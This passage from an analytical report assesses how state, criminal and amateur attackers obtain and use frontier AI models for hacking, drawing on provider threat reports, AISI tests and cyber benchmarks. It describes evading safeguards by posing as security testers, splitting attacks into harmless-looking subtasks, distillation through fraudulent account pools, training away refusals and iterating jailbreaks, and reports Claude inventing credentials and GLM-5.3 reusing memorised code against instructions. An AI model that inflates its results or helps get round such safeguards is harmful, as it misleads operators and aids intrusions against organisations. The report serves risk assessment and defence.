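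Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day with Claude, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and used the results to train its Qwen models. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, but Alibaba switched to a second pool of accounts.

Zhipu's campaign was directly about hacking. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu turned public records of vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag puzzles and collected solutions from another American developer's top model, which Anthropic does not name. Zhipu used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. It had first tried Anthropic's stronger Fable model but gave up when Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then chose the other two models specifically because they considered those models' safeguards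 weaker.

The copy does not inherit the original model's safeguards, because it can be trained without learning to refuse. Anthropic adds that, in its own research, distillation from a frontier model could increase dangerous abilities even when the collected exchanges barely covered the subject, because better general reasoning helps with everything. GLM 5.3 was one of the three models that almost never refused requests from Saebo and colleagues. That fits Anthropic's explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the model's skill came from copying and how much from Zhipu's own work.

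Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit from restrictions on them. Its evidence for the attributions is largely its own data on user accounts. Anthropic describes companies improving their products, and does not show that the Chinese state ordered the campaigns. The state would still benefit, because Chinese developers publish many of the resulting models.

The most important detail for the argument about state attackers is that Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. So distillation draws on the models that providers sell, with safeguards in place, while the most striking test results come from models with those safeguards off. Zhipu's retreat from Fable suggests that safeguards can keep some cyber skill out of the copies as well as away from customers.

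### Ordinary accounts under false pretences

#### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its public product. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

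The operators used Claude Code with its safeguards on. To get around its refusals, they told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing their clients' defences. They also built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and gave each job to a separate instance of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself, and no instance was given the whole plan.

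People chose the targets and made the main decisions. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness, write an exploit and explore the network behind it. A human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude later searched a stolen database for two to six hours, and a human spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to keep. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

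Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

This case casts doubt on the assumption that states work with unrestrained models. The group revealed its targets and methods to Anthropic, an American company, had to deceive Claude to get its help, and lost its accounts when Anthropic noticed. It would have had little reason to accept these drawbacks if it had an equally good model of its own. Most likely it didn't have one, or Claude was enough better than the alternatives to be worth the risk.

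The case doesn't show what the rest of the Chinese state had. Anthropic sees only the use of Claude, and the group may have used other models for the parts it most wanted to hide. There were also signs that the group passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions, and those teams may have had better tools that Anthropic would not have seen. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes the general point that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being monitored. Careful attackers will therefore be underrepresented among those a provider catches.

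Anthropic's report also gave outsiders little to check. It contains no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or samples of malicious code, that other defenders could compare with their own records. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) notes that Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", but the full report doesn't set out the evidence. It also doesn't explain how Anthropic turned request volumes and activity patterns into a share of 80% to 90%.

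The report's description of the operation as "highly sophisticated" is also somewhat at odds with its details, which include mostly standard open-source tools, few successful break-ins and a model that invented results. These objections weaken the claims about autonomy and attribution. They hardly affect the claim most relevant here, that the attackers used a safeguarded commercial model through accounts, because Anthropic's records are good evidence of that.

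#### Later cases

Since then, the evidence that state services use ordinary accounts has become stronger. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006, which Anthropic considers consistent with the group Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. The American and British governments have attributed that group's attacks to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which would put it near the top of RAND's scale. Anthropic published technical indicators this time, and Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods in July.

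GTG-20006 used Claude in almost every part of its work. Its targets included more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and it was particularly interested in military drones. It tampered with hotel wifi to send travellers to its own servers, copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, and stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government body.

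When the group's agents saw signs that security products had recognised its malware, they altered and rebuilt it until it escaped detection again. This is openly offensive work of the kind that OpenAI's models usually refuse, yet the group got a commercial model with safeguards to do it. Anthropic does not say how often Claude refused or how the group got past the refusals.

A second operation, GTG-10007, is harder to classify. Its Chinese-speaking operators, who probably lived in Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations and used Claude around the clock to look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group collected material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. However, two of its members were undergraduates, and the group concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims in China.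 Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not say that the Chinese state ran it.

Google and OpenAI report similar behaviour on their own services:

- A Chinese-linked group that Google tracks as UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor and then asked for help in finding flaws in routers.
- The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them.
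- Accounts described in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) overlapped with known groups and served what looked like Chinese intelligence needs. At least one had registered with an email address that reportedly also sent phishing messages.

The last example suggests that state-linked hackers are not always careful to avoid being watched, but others take more care. Google Threat Intelligence Group found one Chinese-linked group trying out a script that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another used software that pools accounts with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI behind a single connection. Pooling spreads an operation over many accounts and several companies, so each company sees only part of it. Stolen access keys hide the operation further, because the requests appear to come from the key's rightful owner.

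Providers can therefore monitor this route, but they miss some of the activity on it. They also tend to notice misuse after it has happened. Anthropic took ten days after detecting GTG-1002's campaign to map it and ban its accounts, and by then the group had already broken into several organisations.

#### Which model the account holders get

A customer who deceives a provider still gets the ordinary product, with its safeguards. How much of the model's ability he can use through deception depends heavily on the kind of request.

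The newest models seem harder to use in this way. Astra refused far more of OpenAI's jailbreak prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The cyber cases in Anthropic's September report involved misuse of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but not of Fable or Mythos, which Anthropic credits to the stronger safeguards on those two models. That is plausible, given how Zhipu fared with Fable, but Mythos is also closed to ordinary customers, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

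If the pattern holds, a state that relies on accounts gets a model somewhat less capable than the best one on sale. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. A state could therefore use the strongest commercial model for the parts of an operation that look harmless and an open-weight model for the rest. Tests of a single variant do not measure what that combination can do.

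### Which states the stand-in fits

A model tested with its safeguards removed best represents what the United States could use. The leading developers are based there, and with their cooperation US agencies could run a current model without refusals or outside monitoring. Nobody has shown publicly that they do, but no technical obstacle or delay would prevent it. British and American readers who ask what a state could do with such a model usually have a different attacker in mind.

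How well the argument fits Britain and other allies depends on the access they have been given. AISI, which is part of the British government, has tested the Astra models with safeguards disabled, so it has had almost exactly the access that the argument assumes. The agencies in the Daybreak programme have a monitored model for defensive work. An ally that wanted to use a frontier model in secret attacks would need a different kind of agreement.

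China can run models that don't refuse, without a provider watching, but those models are behind the American frontier. A test of an American model without safeguards shows roughly what China's cyber services could do once Chinese developers catch up, or sooner if those services steal the weights. They are capable of such a theft and, according to Google, China has been looking for proprietary models. This is enough reason for developers to plan for a possible theft, but not enough evidence to say that China already has what AISI tested.

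A state's skill at hacking is a poor guide to its access to frontier models, as Russia shows. One of its most capable groups used ordinary Claude accounts. A technician handling data from an agency of its defence ministry used DeepSeek, whose service passed his requests on to Claude and exposed working passwords for a government database. A state with leading models of its own would have had less reason to send its work to Chinese and American companies. Russia's intelligence services might still be able to steal a model, but the evidence so far shows them using models hosted by companies.

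North Korea and most smaller states can get models through accounts and published weights. A test of the strongest open-weight model with its refusals removed is a much better guide to what they could do than a test of Astra, because they can run the open-weight model in private.

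## What a state attacker has that the tested model lacks

Suppose a state had the model that AISI tested on Zero Energy and had trained away any remaining refusals. The state might get better results than AISI did, because scores also depend on the tools, budget and time provided. According to Help Net Security, AISI said that better scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools and organises its work), a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve the results. A state could also train the model further and give it secret exploits or inside knowledge of the target.

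These resources would matter most on targets harder than Zero Energy, where the model fails without help. Astra, for example, failed on its own at every challenge that Irregular labels Elite.

### Further training on hacking

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it studied what further training could add. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but knew how to train one further, could collect suitable data and had millions of dollars for computing. On RAND's scale, that budget is larger than a major criminal group's but smaller than a leading state's budget for a standard operation.

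The researchers first removed the refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. To train it in hacking, they then gave it 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, along with security tools and a web browser, and blocked the websites that contained solutions. They tested the model on professional-level puzzles kept out of training and on five small cyber ranges.

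The extra training raised the score on the professional puzzles by less than the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time. On the ranges, all the models scored zero unless the researchers gave them hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried training the model on another model's successful solutions, and having it propose several next steps and pick the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

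They offer two reasons for the small gain. First, the original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. (Meta suspected the same model of "soft refusals" on similar puzzles, but if those had been holding it back much, this training should have raised the score more.) Second, most of the remaining failures were general mistakes, such as misjudging how long a command would take, misusing a tool or giving up too early, and more hacking practice did little to correct them.

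A state could improve on OpenAI's training data and its simple scaffolding. The puzzles included no real zero-days, whereas a cyber service could train a model on records of its own past operations. But OpenAI used its best training methods, which few states could match. The company had an interest in finding that the model was safe to release, and it described its method only in outline, so outsiders can't repeat the work exactly.

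A bigger problem with applying the study today is its age. The general failures that held gpt-oss back hinder Astra much less, and Astra can work alone for a day or more. Specialist training may achieve more with a model that can already plan its time and use its tools.

### Specialised cyber models of 2026

OpenAI has since trained specialised versions of its own leading models, which gives a more recent indication. ExploitGym tests whether an agent can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports the scores for the two specialised models, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's launch, reports Astra's score.

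| Model | Type | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Specialised version of GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General model | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Specialised version of GPT-6 Astra | 48.5% |

GPT-6 Cyber scored 6.1 percentage points higher than the general model it came from, and 16.4 points higher than the previous specialised model. Astra, a general-purpose model, beat GPT-5.6-Cyber by about 10 points. Astra refuses far more than GPT-5.6-Cyber does, so refusals can't explain its lead. On this test, a new generation of general model brought a larger gain than specialist training did. OpenAI's risk ratings fit this pattern, since it rated Astra as Critical but judged that specialist training had not raised GPT-5.6-Cyber to that level. A state that stole a model and trained it intensively on hacking could therefore still fall behind the next public release.

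The difference was larger between an earlier pair of models. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. OpenAI has since changed how it runs the test, so these scores are comparable with each other but not with those in the table.

#### Willingness and skill

None of these gaps measures skill alone, because OpenAI trained the specialised models both to hack better and to refuse less. A small difference in refusals could explain GPT-6 Cyber's lead over Astra. If Astra had refused 12.6% of the tasks and solved the rest at GPT-6 Cyber's rate of 48.5%, it would have scored 42.4%, which is what it did score. That refusal rate is plausible, because Astra with its filters off left 8% of exploit requests and 23% of red-teaming requests uncompleted in OpenAI's other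 tests.

RemoteExploitBench tests models on known flaws in common server software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL, according to IT-Administrator's *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd*. GPT-6 Cyber solved 95% of the tasks. Astra refused all of them, even through Daybreak Blue, so its score doesn't measure its skill.

OpenAI does claim some gain in skill. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* quotes the company as saying that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". That is the right comparison, but the claim comes without a separate score for the tasks Astra did not refuse. Those tasks may also be easier or less offensive than the ones it refused, so a gain on them might not hold for the rest.

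In the ExploitGym test of both models' predecessors, some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's advantage over Sol may have come from using more computation. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length than Sol and uses more tokens.

GPT-5.6-Cyber also did worse than Sol on two of OpenAI's tests, and greater willingness can't explain a lower score. In one, the models had to find vulnerabilities in a body of code, prove they were real and write them up. OpenAI thinks the specialised model lost points for shorter and less detailed reports. A state might not mind shorter reports, although its operators would still need enough detail to use a finding. The other test was ExploitBench, where Sol did best within the standard limit of 300 turns (rounds of action and response), but the gap narrowed with 600 turns. Specialist training thus made the model better at some parts of an attack and less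 efficient at others, and extra turns made up for some of the loss.

### Private exploits and malware

An attacker who already has a secret exploit can skip finding a flaw and making it usable. No model seems to have received a state's own exploits or malware in a public test, and states keep their collections secret, so outsiders cannot say how much these would add.

Astra's scores on recent flaws give a rough idea of where finished exploits would help an attacker. noze points out that Astra achieved 100% on ExploitBench but only 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra may have met the older flaws in its training data, or the newer ones may simply be harder. Either way, it failed to exploit most of the newer flaws, and an attacker who already had exploits for them could have used those instead.

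But models are also making such a collection much easier to build. GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The exploits let someone with limited rights on a machine gain higher ones. The project cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report cited by The Vanguard USA. That is about $1,270 per exploit, including the work on patches. Some of the flaws may already have been public, which would make exploits for them less valuable to stockpile. Still, a state that never had a large stock could afford to build one this way if it had the model.

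Sol produced 166 exploits with the same testing system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). The difference again reflects both skill and willingness, since Sol usually refuses direct requests for help gaining higher privileges.

Defenders use these models too, which makes the flaws that states have already collected less useful. OpenAI reported its findings to the Linux and Firefox maintainers. When they fix a flaw, any state that had found it independently can no longer use it on updated machines.

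There is less evidence on malware. Help Net Security's *The energy sector is ground zero for global cyber activity* (2025) reports that STORM-0817, a group linked to Iran, used AI to debug its malware. So some state-linked hackers bring their own code to a model, but the report doesn't measure how much the code improved.

### Knowledge of the target

A spy service may have a network diagram, a stolen password or an informant before an operation begins. AISI gave the agents on Zero Energy only their goal. The gpt-oss study comes closest to measuring how much such knowledge helps. Its models failed every range without hints and had some success with hints. But those models were weak by today's standards, and a hint from someone who knows the solution is more useful than most of the information a spy service gathers.

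Newer models can find out more about a network on their own. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, put one of OpenAI's cyber models on a mock power plant network and "told it almost nothing", according to a statement from its chief AI officer quoted by Help Net Security. The model distinguished the industrial equipment from the ordinary computers and found two zero-days in engineering software. This was a single demonstration, and Dragos, which works with OpenAI, gave no success rate. The result suggests that a network diagram is less useful to an attacker whose model can map the network itself. An informant would remain more useful, because an agent can't learn from scanning a network which documents a foreign ministry considers important.

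Models can also give a state background knowledge it lacks. CyberAv3ngers, another group with suspected links to Iran, used GPT models to study programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery.

### Tools and skilled operators

Scaffolding can matter as much as the model, at least when the model is weak. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a system around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters to find software flaws. They wrote rules for spotting suspicious code, assembled sample exploits and added a tool to check whether an attack crashed the program. The system found all 9 flaws they had planted in a test program. Without the handmade parts, the model triggered none of them and pointed to the right line of code for only 2.

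Most of the skill in that system came from the people who built it. Frontier models need less help, but scaffolding can still make a large difference to them. Riegler and colleagues cite AgentFlow, a project that searches automatically for better scaffolding. On 89 command-line tasks, the same model scored from 20% to 80% depending on which publicly ranked scaffolding it used. AgentFlow later used an open-weight model to find ten unknown vulnerabilities in a real web browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten. The search took seven days on 192 graphics processors (the chips that run AI models), which a state could easily afford.

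The value of a human operator is harder to quantify. AISI did not measure it for Zero Energy, and no published experiment from 2026 seems to compare an agent attacking a network alone with the same agent directed by an expert. The GTG-1002 operators directed Claude and checked its claims, but nobody repeated the campaign without them to measure how much they helped.

Testers could measure how much a human operator adds by adapting an experiment from outside cybersecurity. In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave participants eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The pilot measured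 the benefit of replacing one model with a better one. To measure the operator's contribution, testers would have to keep the model the same and vary the amount of human help.

Without such experiments, it is harder to infer from OpenAI's risk levels what a state could do with a model. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened systems "without human intervention", or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. A model that needs an expert to correct it twice a day would meet neither condition. A state service could provide that expert, so it might be able to do what the definition describes with a model below the Critical level.

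### Larger budgets and months of time

AISI has measured how computing budgets affect agents' performance on cyber tasks. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only when they could use more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. The newest models kept improving beyond 100 million tokens. No model AISI tested could finish "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million.

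An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2.30 per million tokens, so a billion would cost roughly $2,300, which a small company could pay.

State budgets would start to matter on much longer tasks. If the pattern continued, a task that takes an expert a year would need trillions of tokens, and each trillion would cost about $2.3 million at the same price. One trillion would therefore exceed RAND's $1 million limit for a major criminal group but fall within its $10 million limit for a leading state's standard operation. This is a rough extrapolation, and newer models may need fewer tokens.

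A well-funded attacker can also pay for repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the retrained gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. They thought 367 attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching public code in private, but would deter one trying to stay hidden on a live system.

A state attacker can use months of time in ways that a token budget can't replace. It can spread suspicious actions over weeks, wait for a company to install a vulnerable product, or abandon one supplier and try another. No public test seems to have measured whether an agent can keep an intrusion going for months without losing track of what it has done.

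### Absolute ability and added ability

With all these resources, a state would probably achieve more with a model than a tester does. But the model may not give the state a large advantage, because leading states could break into well-defended networks before these models existed. An attacker's absolute ability is what it can do with the model. Its added ability is the difference between that and what it could do without the model.

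A more capable attacker can gain less from AI than a weaker one. In an invented example, a state's team succeeds in 80% of its operations against some type of target without AI and 85% with it, while a less experienced group goes from 5% to 40%. The state is still by far the more capable attacker, but the model adds 5 percentage points to its success rate and 35 to the other group's.

A cyber range measures what the model does alone. That is a reasonable estimate of how much the model adds to an attacker's ability if the attacker could not attack the network without it, but a poor estimate for a state, because the model may duplicate work that the state's own staff would have done.

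Riegler and colleagues describe a draft scale from Anthropic that scores a jailbreak zero if a publicly available tool could produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time. Applying the same method to a state would mean comparing the model with the state's own experts and secret tools, and outsiders don't know what those can do. Public tests therefore can't establish how much a model adds to a leading state service.

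One good reason to doubt that a model would add little to a state attacker's abilities is that even experts report large savings of time. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, which helped AISI build Zero Energy, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber had solved problems in less than a day that earlier models had failed to solve in weeks of on-and-off attempts. This is a partner's endorsement, not a controlled comparison, but it comes from people who were already skilled.

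The other reason is that success rates don't measure how many operations an attacker can carry out. If a model halved the staff a leading state needed for each operation, the same people could carry out twice as many, even if no single operation became more likely to succeed. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks in this way. Work a model can't do, such as recruiting informants, would limit the increase.

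### Stealth and control

A state also has more to lose than a tester if its agent is clumsy. Defenders who notice an intrusion may discover the secret exploit behind it, close off access that took years to obtain and identify the government responsible. AISI acknowledges that its ranges have had no penalties for setting off alerts, so a noisy agent can get the same score as one stealthy enough for a state to trust on a real network.

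Extra computing may not help an attacker much in avoiding detection. According to The Decoder, AISI found that it helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit, and hardly at all where feedback is missing or late. An intruder usually gets no immediate sign that someone has noticed him. A state can partly make up for this by building a copy of the target with the same security products and practising there. The Russian group GTG-20006 did something similar on a smaller scale when its agents rebuilt their malware until security software stopped recognising it.

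Control is easier to test than stealth, and OpenAI has some results. ETV Bharat reports that in a honeypot test like the one OpenAI gave Sol, GPT-5.6-Cyber left the decoys alone in 94.49% of cases and GPT-6 Cyber in 99.93%, both without additional safety instructions. A state would value that restraint, because an agent that enters the wrong machine can expose an operation. However, retraining GPT-6 Cyber to attack without authorisation might make it less likely to stay within any limits, including those the state sets.

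These problems hardly arise when the model works on the state's own machines, where it can write exploits, repair malware and search stolen files without alerting anyone. A cautious state would probably use the model most freely there. Inside a well-defended network, it would probably supervise the model closely or use people instead.

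## What the results say about criminals and other attackers

Criminals and amateurs lack most of the routes by which a state might get a frontier model without safeguards. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, these attackers could use either the public version, which refuses most openly offensive requests, or a less capable open-weight model. AISI's Zero Energy results apply to neither, so they overstate what these attackers could do at the time. How long that remains true depends on how well the public models' safeguards hold and how soon open-weight models catch up.

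Non-state attackers also vary a good deal. The table compares three kinds on RAND's scale. Ransomware groups, the best funded of the three, encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key.

| Attacker | Place on RAND's scale | Models within reach on release day | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | OC1 | The public model, or an open-weight model on rented machines | Can't easily tell a working attack from a broken one |
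| Ordinary criminal group | OC2 to the lower part of OC3 | The same, plus the public model through stolen accounts | Probably nobody who can retrain a model |
| Well-funded ransomware group | Top of OC3 | The same, plus an open-weight model with its refusals trained away | Less money and time than a state |

Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy makes no immediate difference to an amateur whose first request is refused. An ordinary criminal group can expect results closer to those of the best open-weight model. A ransomware group can probably beat that model's test scores, because its experts can direct the model and build tools for it.

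### Getting past the public model's refusals

Astra seems much harder to misuse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI credits the improvement to new training of the model itself, and its classifiers are a separate layer of protection. According to Astra's system card, the improvement extends to longer sessions, which matters because an intrusion takes many steps.

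An attacker can try again, so the 8.5% is not their overall chance of success. If ten such prompts were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. But prompts that rely on the same trick tend to fail together, and repeated attempts can draw the provider's attention. One successful request is also rarely enough for an intrusion.

Riegler and colleagues measured how persistence affects attacks on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Five copies of a very small model wrote 225 attacks on each target, asking for instructions for explosives, a phishing email or help with hacking a computer. The copies shared the attacks that worked and varied them over 15 rounds. According to an AI judge, the success rate rose from about 33% in the first two rounds to 73% in the last against GPT-4o, and from about 7% to 47% against Claude Sonnet 4.

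Many of these successes would have been useless to an attacker. One of the researchers read every response that the judge counted as a success, looking for concrete steps that someone could carry out. GPT-4o supplied such steps in 103 of its 225 responses, and Claude Sonnet 4 in none. The exact figures depend on one reader's threshold, but three automated graders using a published scoring guide ranked the two models in the same order. Riegler and colleagues also cite research in which jailbreaks reduced models' accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 92%, and amateurs are the attackers least likely to notice that an answer is wrong.

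Specialists can still get around the safeguards. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025, states that every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way. But between generations of models, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request, had risen from minutes to several hours. AISI also got past the cyber safeguards of the later GPT-5.5 within hours, and OpenAI updated them in response.

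Needing several hours of specialist work would stop most amateurs, but a well-funded group could easily pay for it. If someone shares a working method, amateurs can use it too, until the provider blocks it. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock programme to investigate newly reported jailbreaks, and it has widened its monitoring of high-risk users to catch misuse spread over several conversations. This monitoring works best against someone who keeps using the same account. A group with a supply of stolen or fraudulent accounts can spread its attempts across them.

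### What open-weight models will do

Attackers can avoid these obstacles by choosing another model. In September 2026, Scale, an American company that tests models for AI developers, compared six models using 1,849 human-written cyber misuse prompts. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An AI judge counted a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a violation rate of 44% for the leading open-weight model. The closed frontier models all had rates under 16%, and two of them were under 1%.

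The open-weight model gave a usable offensive answer to about 814 prompts, while each of the two best closed models did so for at most 18. Some closed models may have been far more permissive than those two, so an attacker who fails with one provider may do better with another.

The 44% is too low if some of the open-weight model's answers were cooperative but too vague to count. The test also used single questions, whereas an attacker would more often use a model as an agent. Scale sells this kind of testing, and no one has independently checked its results, but other testers have also found that open-weight models rarely refuse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of two such models. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past these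 refusals.

Irregular then tested how well an open-weight model can carry out attacks by running Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios from CyScenarioBench, its suite of multi-stage attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused nothing and completed three scenarios at least once. In those three, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, coordinated work across several machines, and wrote and repaired its own scripts. Irregular called this its strongest result for an open-weight model.

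Astra had solved 9 of 10 scenarios in the same suite at least once. GLM-5.3's 3 of 13 is far behind, though the comparison is rough because the number of scenarios differs. Zhipu had announced GLM-5.3 less than three weeks before Astra's release. A criminal picking a model in early September therefore had to choose between one that refused Irregular's tasks less and one that was much better at them.

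A separate Irregular test gives a reason to be cautious about GLM-5.3's skill at finding flaws. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original. GLM-5.3 kept reproducing memorised code even when Irregular explicitly prohibited it. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so the behaviour isn't unique to open-weight models.

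### The four-to-seven-month lag

AISI estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding a closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two releases. It tested the models on its cyber ranges and on 70 short tasks that vary from beginner to expert level. The results for "The Last Ones" come from ten runs per model.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
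|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | More than 7 months |

AISI estimates an overall lag of 4–7 months for GLM-5.2, the better of the two open-weight models, down from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The lag is longer on the range, which resembles a real intrusion more closely than the short tasks do, but AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI made no special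 effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so an attacker who did might get slightly better results.

According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre put the lag at 4 to 6 months and concluded that "Astra-comparable cyber capabilities will likely become available in open models during 2027". Counting from Astra's release, any lag of 4 to 10 months would end in that year. A lag of 4 months would end in early January, one of 7 months in early April, and one of 10 months, the top of AISI's range for 2025, in July.

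The forecast assumes that developers of open-weight models will keep up as well as before, but there are some reasons to doubt that they will. AISI matched GLM-5.2 to closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Irregular compares GLM-5.3's progress with a pattern that began in closed models with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. That gap is slightly longer than the lag AISI estimated. Safeguards may also slow the copying of closed models, as they did when Zhipu gave up collecting cyber answers from Anthropic's Fable.

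However, the lag had been shrinking, and a developer can do little to slow the spread of an open-weight model except postpone its release. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) considered GLM-5.3 so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of further safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu then published them under a licence that lets anyone use and alter the model. The delay added little to a lag of several months, and nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded since.

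#### Hardware and running costs

An attacker also has to run the model, and the largest open-weight models are far too big for a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1,400 gigabytes and need at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the same compression, GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters would take up 160 gigabytes. That would fill two such chips, so an attacker would need at least a third for the memory the model uses while it runs. A ransomware group could buy that hardware, but an amateur would have to rent it or pay a company that hosts the model and may keep records.

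The price of running a model would not stop either of them. AISI calculated that 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. RAND's $1,000 budget for an amateur would cover 21 such runs with GLM-5.2 or about 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro is weaker than GLM-5.2 on ranges, but an attacker who doesn't mind failing can afford many attempts with it.

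### Whether restricting models holds back the typical attacker

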